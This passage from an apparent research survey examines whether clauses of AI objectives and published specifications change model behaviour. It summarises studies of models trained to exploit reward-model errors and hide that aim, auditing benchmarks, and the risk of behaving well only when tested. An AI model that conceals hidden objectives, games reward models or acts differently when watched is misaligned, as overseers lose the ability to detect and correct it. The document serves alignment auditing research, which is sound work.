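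Some ambiguities would remain even with unlimited pairs. Any part of the true reward that depends only on the prompt cancels, as in DPO. The scale of the reward also can't be determined, because doubling θ and halving α leaves the probability of every pair unchanged. And if the two models' texts never differ in some combination of features, only the starting distribution determines that combination's weight.

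The method also can't represent objectives that depend on the prompt, such as "avoid toxicity only when the prompt looks like a test", because its reward depends only on the continuation. Bou and colleagues acknowledge that weighted sums of fixed features are restrictive for complex behaviour. A narrow distribution shows only that few rewards of the assumed form fit well, and the true reward may not have that form.

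Finally, the method treats every consistent difference between the models as part of the trained model's objective. If training also happened to shorten sentences, the method would give short sentences a positive weight. This is the planner problem again, because the pairs can't be used to distinguish aims from side effects.

### Planting an objective

Researchers can also test auditing methods by giving a model a known objective and seeing whether people can find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) count a model as having an objective if its behaviour is consistent with pursuing that objective in many settings, including some not seen in training. They trained Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku to do whatever it believed reward models score highly, even where users would dislike it.

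Researchers first trained the model on roughly 520,000 generated documents about a fictional Oxford study, which lists 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as preferring recipes that contain chocolate. They then fine-tuned the model on answers that exploit 47 of the errors. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to reward exploiting those 47 and to penalise any mention of reward-model errors. Under hostile questioning, the share of answers that discussed the errors fell from 39% to 3%.

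A model that exploits the 47 errors could have just learned 47 separate habits. Marks and colleagues therefore measured how often the model exploited the other five, which it had only read about. The table gives the share of relevant answers that exploited an error.

| Stage | 47 reinforced errors | 5 held-out errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 23% | 17% |
| After reading the documents | 21% | 20% |
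| After fine-tuning | 33% | 34% |
| After reinforcement learning | 37% | 45% |

They also put news articles in the prompt, one of which reported a new error, such as a preference for unnecessary blocks of code. The final model catered to such preferences more often when the article attributed them to reward models rather than to others, such as mathematicians. The original model made almost no distinction. Without the documents, the same training produced much less of this behaviour, so the model's beliefs about reward models were part of the cause.

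### Four teams look for it

Four teams who knew nothing about the training then investigated the model. One of the held-out errors was adding verses about the task to the end of poems. The teams had to explain why the model did this and identify more than 90% of the errors.

| Team | Access | Time elapsed | Total researcher time | Found the objective |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Weights and training data | 1.5 hours | 1.5 hours | Yes |
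| 2 | Weights and training data | 11 hours | 31 hours | Yes |
| 3 | Weights and training data, but no sparse autoencoders | 6 hours | 10 hours | Yes |
| 4 | Conversation with the model only | Over 14 hours | Over 70 hours | No |

A *sparse autoencoder* breaks a model's internal activity into many features, each of which tends to respond to a recognisable kind of text. Team 1 gave the model a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors" and looked at which features became active. One of them was also active on the documents about reward models, which made up only 1 in 10,000 of the pretraining documents. Team 2 found the same documents using features and *prefilling*, writing the first words of the model's answer and letting it continue.

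Team 3 used prefilling to get the model to mention reward models and an Oxford study. The team found the documents by searching for an invented name that the language model that wrote them had happened to use repeatedly. The team was about to search for "reward model" anyway. Team 4 identified fewer than 15% of the errors.

Team 4 lacked both the weights and the data, so its failure doesn't show which of them mattered. Team 3's success suggests that the data mattered, because in practice it never used the weights. There were too few teams for firm comparisons, and they differed in size and background. Access also didn't guarantee success, since a researcher who tried an early version with the same access as Teams 1 and 2 failed after nine hours.

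Marks and colleagues later compared eight techniques, this time already knowing the model's objective. Searching the data by meaning worked well and required no access to the model. With Team 1's sentence as the query, it ranked one of the documents 20th. Searching usually failed when the auditor started from an example of the behaviour, such as a recipe with chocolate, and sparse autoencoders still had an advantage in those cases.

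Some techniques needed only conversation or raw text. With one prefilled opening, 11% of answers mentioned reward models or human feedback. Asking the model to complete a passage about "the assistant", instead of answering as the assistant, revealed key information 11.4% of the time, and having it write the user's side of the conversation did so 1.2% of the time. Adding random noise to its internal activity never raised the rate above 1%.

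### The open replication

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the training on Llama 3.3 70B, a model with public weights, using DPO for the later stages, and released the result. The model again exploited held-out errors, and after training against hostile questions it almost never revealed its objective. Having the model complete passages about the assistant or write the user's side of the conversation also failed to reveal the objective, so the success of these techniques in the original study may have depended on how well that model concealed its objective.

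A sparse autoencoder trained only on the original Llama still had a feature that was active both on the documents and where the model exploited many different errors. The feature was also active on chemistry and other technical text. No blind teams took part, so it isn't known whether an auditor would have noticed or understood the feature.

### Benchmarks of auditing methods

Testing with only one planted objective gives a small sample. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI agent investigates each model and submits ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and succeeds if any guess matches.

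The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs using only ordinary conversation. The best extra tool, in which another model wrote varied openings for the target to complete, raised this to 58.0%. Tools for examining the model's internals helped on some models but did worse overall than the best prompting tools. A tool meant to make models more honest by altering their internal activity reduced success to 22.3%, partly because the models confessed to faults they didn't have.

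The agent's success depended about as much on how the model had been taught its behaviour as on which tool the agent used. Averaged over tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest type of model, which had learned its behaviour from documents describing it. The agent succeeded 22.2% of the time on the hardest type, which had learned from example conversations and then had stronger training against confessing.

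Some models may also be easier to audit because they show the planted behaviour more strongly. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, controlled for this by matching how often different versions showed the same harmless quirk. *Activation oracles*, which are language models trained to describe another model's internal activity, identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in directly trained models, but 16.3% of the time in models that had learned it from another model's outputs. The rate was 5.6% when that other model had learned the quirk by DPO.

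Planting a behaviour can also damage a model in ways that affect the audit. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examined 19 of the Lottery models with the *logit lens*, which translates internal activity into likely next words. The lens revealed quirks more clearly in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (correlation 0.76). So a tool may fail on a benchmark because the model is damaged, or succeed because narrow training left unusually clear traces.

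Even the benchmark's record of how its models behave needs checking. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models before using any. Each had to show its documented behaviour on more than half of the relevant prompts, and clearly more often than the model it came from. The paper's method then worked on all seven models it was tested on.

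### Detecting an objective and ruling out its rivals

These results show that a method can detect a particular planted objective, but not that it could distinguish that objective from another that agrees with it on every input tested. AuditBench doesn't require that distinction, because it counts a correct description of the behaviour as success whatever explains it.

Marks and colleagues recognise that a model could show all 52 behaviours without caring about reward models. Team 4 couldn't rule out that someone had trained each behaviour in. The article test distinguishes fixed habits from caring about reward models, because fixed habits wouldn't extend to an error the model had only just read about.

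But other rival explanations might pass that test. The documents describe AI systems that behave in these ways, so the model may have learned to act the way it predicts AI systems act. Such a model would exploit the held-out errors and could also respond more to articles about reward models than to articles about mathematicians.

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing whether auditors can tell rival objectives apart. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions using hidden rules. Each rule depends on one to four of ten listed facts, for example about a car. The auditor sees the model's decisions on ten inputs and has to predict its decisions on others.

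Ten decisions are consistent with many rules. Even if every fact were yes-or-no, about 7,000 rules would use at most three facts and give "yes" for half of all inputs. Ten decisions can form only 1,024 patterns, so on average about seven of these rules would share each pattern.

When the models gave no explanations, auditors without extra tools predicted 75.0% of the unseen decisions. The best internal method, which estimates how much each fact contributes to a decision, raised this to 79.7%. Sparse autoencoders, the logit lens and tracing the models' internal circuits did not reliably improve predictions. For rules with four facts, every method scored between 57% and 61%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

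### Evidence beyond behaviour

One can reply that auditors inside an AI company can examine more than a model's behaviour. In the auditing game, the training data contained no examples of the added verses, which was evidence against the model having been trained directly to add them. The model's outputs could not have shown that the data lacked such examples.

Such evidence was unusually easy to use in the game because the documents stated the errors outright. Marks and colleagues expect real objectives to arise from many parts of the data, perhaps without any text stating them. The data alone don't determine what a model learns. In the open replication, a model trained on the documents and then with DPO generalised to the held-out errors, but one trained on the same documents and then fine-tuned only on high-scoring answers did not.

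Evidence from inside a model can show what produces a behaviour. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) planted three objectives, including promoting a fictional dessert brand, in models from two families. In all six runs, its method ranked a feature for the planted objective first. Suppressing these features reduced the planted behaviour from 100% to 0%. But the objectives were conspicuous, and none of the models used for comparison had them.

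Zhong and colleagues prove that any internal readout can raise the best achievable accuracy in predicting a model's decision on a new input by at most √(I/2), where I is the information the readout gives about that decision beyond what the auditor already has. A readout that looks the same under two rival objectives therefore can't help the auditor choose between them.

This could happen with the model trained to please reward models. A feature for reward-model errors might be active both in that model and in one that imitates the AI systems in the documents, and suppressing it might stop the behaviour in both. An auditor could try to tell the two models apart with an article reporting that reward models prefer blocks of code but AI systems avoid writing them. Only the first model should then add code blocks.

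## Checking a written objective clause by clause

If someone has the text of a model's objective and can retrain the model, they can change one clause and see whether the retrained model acts differently. They don't have to infer the objective from behaviour.

Some developers now publish such texts. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for its Claude models, and states that the content "directly shapes Claude's behavior" through training. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec the company's formal framework for model behaviour. Both descriptions are about the document as a whole, which can shape a model a great deal even if many of its clauses make no difference.

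The European Union's AI Act requires developers to record some of this information. Annex IV lists the technical documentation required for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and Annex XI does the same for general-purpose models. Both lists include what the system or model is designed to optimise for and "the relevance of the different parameters". The Act doesn't define "parameters" here. The word could mean the weights on different parts of the objective, but elsewhere in Annex XI it means the numbers inside the model, and there can be billions of those, too many to usefully describe the relevance of each.

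Even a complete and accurate record might not show which parts of an objective change an agent's behaviour. Suppose a developer records a diversity bonus with a weight of 5 and, under training methods, GRPO with groups of two. Both entries are true, but a reader would have to know that the bonus cancels in groups of two to see that it has no effect. A comparison with a system trained on a different objective would reveal the problem directly, but neither annex requires one.

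### Removing one clause

The test applies the definition of "inert" to a document, where p is the clause being checked, q is the rest of the document, and everything else stays fixed.

1. State the behaviour that the clause should change, in a form that someone can count.
2. Find situations in which the document recommends one act with the clause and another without it.
3. Write a version without the clause, and another that reverses it.
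4. Train the model on each version several times from the same starting point. If the model reads the document in its prompt, change the prompt instead.
5. Compare the differences between versions with the differences between runs on the same version.

A hypothetical assistant that manages people's files has a written objective to finish tasks with few interruptions, protect anything the user would miss, and ask before deleting files, even if the user has given it general permission to tidy up. To test the clause about asking, an evaluator can count how often the assistant asks before it deletes anything.

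| Request | Act without the clause | Act with the clause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Summarise a report | Write the summary | Write the summary |
| Tidy a folder with the only copy of a thesis | Ask | Ask |
| Tidy a folder of duplicate downloads | Delete the duplicates | Ask |

Only requests like the last one can reveal the clause's effect. An auditor who tested the assistant on theses would see it ask every time and might conclude that the clause was responsible, although the instruction to protect valuable files also recommends asking. As with overlapping terms in a reward, one would have to remove both the clause and that instruction to see a difference on theses. To find useful requests, one can give a language model the two versions of the document, ask what each recommends, and keep the requests where the answers differ.

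Suppose the developer trains five models on each version and tests them all on the same 400 requests, each of which asks for duplicates to be tidied up. These numbers are invented too.

| Version | Share of requests on which each model asks | Average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full document | 66%, 71%, 74%, 76%, 78% | 73% |
| Clause removed | 31%, 38%, 39%, 42%, 45% | 39% |
| Clause reversed | 6%, 8%, 9%, 11%, 11% | 9% |

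Removing the clause reduces asking by 34 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 27 to 41, so the clause is decisive. But two models trained on the same full document differ by 12 points in how often they ask. A developer who trained only one model per version could easily mistake a gap of that size for the effect of a clause. Testing on more requests wouldn't help much, because most of this variation comes from training.

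The reversed version is useful when removing the clause has no effect. If the models without the clause had also asked 73% of the time, the reversed version's 9% would show that training can teach a rule of this kind. The assistant would already have the habit of asking, from its earlier training or from the other clauses.

Finding no difference only rules out effects above a certain size. When runs vary this much, five per version can at best rule out effects larger than about 7 points. Ruling out a 3-point effect would take more than 20 runs per version, which few developers could afford for a large model.

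Changing a prompt takes far less work than retraining a model. *Reflect* (2026) describes a method that needs no training, in which a model reasons about a set of written principles after drafting its response. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) trains models to reason about whatever principles they receive. Each training prompt comes with a randomly sampled set, and the evaluation uses principles that were absent from training. With a model like this, one can remove a clause from the prompt and rerun the test, but the result applies only to the clause in the prompt. If earlier training has taught the model to ask before deleting, removing that clause from the prompt may change nothing, even though the same clause determined the behaviour in training.

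### Finding where the difference disappears

Suppose that removing the clause has no effect, and the assistant deletes duplicates without asking under either version. This could have several causes, all of which produce the same behaviour in the finished model. To tell them apart, the developer can trace the difference the clause should have made through each stage of training and look for where it disappears.

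| Compare with and without the clause | Explanation if there is no difference | Further evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recommended acts on any request | The clause never conflicts with the rest | A wide search, including odd requests, finds no disagreement |
| Recommended acts on training requests | Training never exercises the clause | Adding suitable requests makes it decisive |
| Scores for the same responses | The grader ignores the clause | A careful reader of the document scores them differently |
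| Updates to the model | The algorithm cancels the clause | The same scores have an effect under another algorithm |
| Behaviour after training | The model did not learn the clause | Longer training, or a more capable model, produces the behaviour |

A clause can have no effect on training even when the grader applies it correctly. For example, if a clause penalises deleting without asking and the assistant never asks, every response in a GRPO group receives the same penalty. GRPO compares each response's score with the group average, so the penalty cancels out. Adding a few responses that do ask would fix this, because the scores within a group would then differ.

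The right remedy depends on the cause. Stronger wording won't help if the training requests never involve deletion, and adding requests that do won't help if the grader doesn't score compliance with the clause. Several causes can also apply at once, so the clause may still have no effect after a developer fixes one of them.

The last stage needs two sets of requests, those used in training and new ones. A model that asks only on the training requests has learned something narrower than the clause. Having the model recite the clause is poor evidence either way, because a model can state a rule correctly without following it.

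An outsider with just the published document and the finished model can make only the first of these comparisons. The others require training requests, scores or updates. A disclosure rule meant to show whether clauses matter would have to cover those.

### Changing the weights on a constitution

In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) came close to running this test on a real document. They used a language model to turn Claude's constitution into 329 items, each describing one behaviour that a judge can score, such as overstating certainty. Then they had three open models (Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B) rank candidate responses with the constitution as a guide. For each model, they fitted weights to the items so that the weighted total predicted that model's rankings.

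The experiments used only 89 of the 329 items, mainly those on which the candidate responses differed meaningfully. Many of the rest describe behaviour that rarely or never came up. So nearly three-quarters of the items could not influence the trained models, although some of them would have applied with a different set of prompts.

Gaebler and colleagues tested what an item did by changing its weight while keeping the prompts, candidates and training procedure the same. For each prompt, they picked the response with the highest total, then fine-tuned the model on the chosen responses. When they raised the weight on conservative arguments and lowered the weight on liberal ones, all three models' answers moved towards conservative positions, even on political topics left out of training. A higher weight on helpfulness made the answers more helpful but also more harmful. The researchers had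 chosen prompts for which the more helpful of two responses was the less safe one.

This design also lets researchers check a new weight before any training, using little compute. If the same candidate still wins for every prompt under the new weight, the training examples are identical. The change then has no effect for this set of candidates, and the resulting models can differ only by chance.

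The constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy, defined here as adjusting an assessment to match the user's opinion. But the reward fitted to Gemma's rankings gave sycophancy a positive weight, while the weight was near zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS. The same text therefore produced three different incentives, depending on which model did the grading. Gemma's positive weight doesn't prove that it favoured sycophancy itself, because the weight may reflect some other quality that accompanies sycophancy, but training on this reward would still have encouraged sycophantic answers.

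Because sycophancy had its own item, the researchers could detect and correct it. They asked models to rate the same text once after the user said they liked it and once after the user said they disliked it. Penalising sycophancy substantially narrowed the gap between the two ratings for all three models, including on a type of text not used in training.

In another experiment, they changed the preference labels instead of the weights, flipping some to favour gender stereotypes in job recommendations. With ordinary neural reward models, the more labels they flipped, the more stereotyped the trained model's recommendations became. With the itemised reward, the recommendations changed little. Its item on discrimination records whether a response treats comparable people differently but not which group benefits, so it can't represent a preference for stereotypes.

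None of these experiments deletes a passage of the constitution and repeats the whole process. Changing an item's weight tests only what happens after grading. The researchers also fine-tuned on fixed sets of responses, and they leave open whether reinforcement learning, which searches harder for high scores, would exploit behaviour that the items don't cover.

### Putting clauses in conflict

The second step of the test, finding situations where a clause matters, is hard to do by hand for a long document. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) automated something similar in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*. They took 3,307 values that Claude models express in conversations, such as "diplomatic cooperation", and drew 150,000 random pairs. Language models then wrote requests in which the two values in each pair conflict, along with versions in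 which the user favours one value. This produced over 410,000 scenarios.

Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the scenarios. A judge scored each answer from 0 to 6 on how strongly it favoured each value, and the standard deviation of the scores measured how much the models disagreed. Zhang and colleagues then checked five OpenAI models, including GPT-4.1 and o3, against OpenAI's Model Spec. Three language models judged compliance by majority vote. The table gives results for 1,000 scenarios of each kind, where "fail" includes answers whose compliance was ambiguous.

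| Scenarios | All five models pass | All five fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 76.1% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 39.3% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the OpenAI models | 17.9% | 5.1% |

Zhang and colleagues argue that if very different answers all fail, the specification is probably at fault. In some cases two principles clashed. Refusing a request with a possible research use violated "assume best intentions", while answering it violated the safety rules.

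The results show where clauses compete, but not which clause caused an answer. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although a clause in the Model Spec requires them to present views from any point on a spectrum of opinion. The principle of factual accuracy may have outweighed that clause, as Zhang and colleagues suggest, or the models may never have learned the clause well. Retraining the models without the accuracy principle would help to decide, because if they still refused, that principle could not be the whole explanation.

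Sometimes the models' answers differed a lot and all of them passed. When asked how to build weapons for self-defence, every OpenAI model refused to explain how to make a gun, but only some suggested safer ways to protect oneself. The judges found nothing in the Model Spec that favoured either kind of refusal, so a compliance score would miss any clause whose only effect was to make refusals more helpful.

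The judges are another source of error. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% of 5,000 responses as problematic, while o3 flagged 35.5% of the same responses, and any two judges agreed only 68% to 77% of the time. When a homeschool science curriculum left out evolution and climate change at the parent's request, o3 passed it because it contained nothing false, while Claude 4 Sonnet failed it for omitting well-established science. Switching judges can therefore change a compliance score by more than many individual clauses would. In a clause-removal test, the same judge has to score both versions with the version labels hidden.

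*SpecEval* (2025) scores 16 models from six companies on separate statements from published specifications, using test prompts written by GPT-4.1. A high score shows that a model acts as a statement requires, but not that the statement caused the behaviour. As a rough comparison, *SpecEval* also scores companies' models against other companies' specifications. If a model scores just as well on a statement from another company's specification, common training data or widely shared ideas about good behaviour may explain both scores.

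### When a model can't do what a clause forbids

A clause can also seem to work because the model lacks the ability to break it. The evaluation organisation METR faced a version of this problem when it reviewed Anthropic's case that its models pose little risk of catastrophe through misalignment (pursuing aims their developers did not intend). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues, among other things, that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour would very probably have been noticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm.

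In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote that METR's best guess was that the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and put less weight on safeguards and alignment training. However, they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but Jurkovic and colleagues state that it made no redactions and that none of their conclusions changed before publication.

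Good behaviour reveals little under these conditions. As a hypothetical example, suppose an observer is 90% confident that a model has the intended objective, in which case it would never attempt a catastrophe. If it has a bad objective, it would attempt one but fail 99% of the time. A period without a catastrophe then raises the observer's confidence only to 90.1%. If a model with a bad objective would succeed half the time, the same period would raise it to 94.7%.

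If a model can do only one thing, its behaviour is almost no evidence about its objective, as with the courier and the closed workshop. METR's earlier review (2026) of Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 relied partly on several weeks of deployment without major incidents. That record is reasonable evidence that the model was not about to cause a disaster, but it would be much weaker evidence about a more capable successor with the same objective.

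Smaller violations are more informative because current models are able to commit them. If a model could get round a minor restriction unnoticed and repeatedly doesn't, that is evidence about whether it learned the relevant clause, provided it doesn't recognise the test. Anthropic acknowledges, as a limitation of its argument, that models may be aware of evaluations more often than it believes. If a model behaves well only when it thinks someone is testing it, a clause could determine its behaviour during the test but have no effect elsewhere.

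### Whether inert clauses do any harm

An inert clause leaves the agent's behaviour as it is, but it can still do harm by changing what people do. A company that reads that the file assistant always asks before deleting may stop making backups, and a regulator may treat the risk as dealt with. If the clause has no effect on the assistant, both would have been better off without it.

A clause can also start to affect behaviour only in deployment, where nobody has tested its effects. Suppose the developer trains and tests the file assistant with the document in its prompt, but only later gives it a tool for deleting files. The clause about asking has no effect during testing. Later, a customer lets the assistant delete files and leaves it running overnight to keep a server's disk from filling up. The assistant stops to ask for permission, nobody answers, and the server crashes.

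Conversely, a clause that training never exercised may have no effect on a language model, even in the situation it was written for. A planner uses its reward function every time it plans, so the lava penalty takes effect as soon as the planner encounters lava. A trained language model may not have access to its document when it acts.

The agent may also have learned the clause by reading about it. In the auditing game described earlier, Marks and colleagues' model exploited errors it had only read about, after training had rewarded it for exploiting similar ones. So a developer can't assume that an unexercised clause will or won't take effect when needed.

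Some inert clauses are still worth keeping. A rule against something no current model can do takes little effort to keep, and the public can learn from it what the developer has committed to. The developer should record that the rule is untested, and test it once a model has the abilities or tools to break it.
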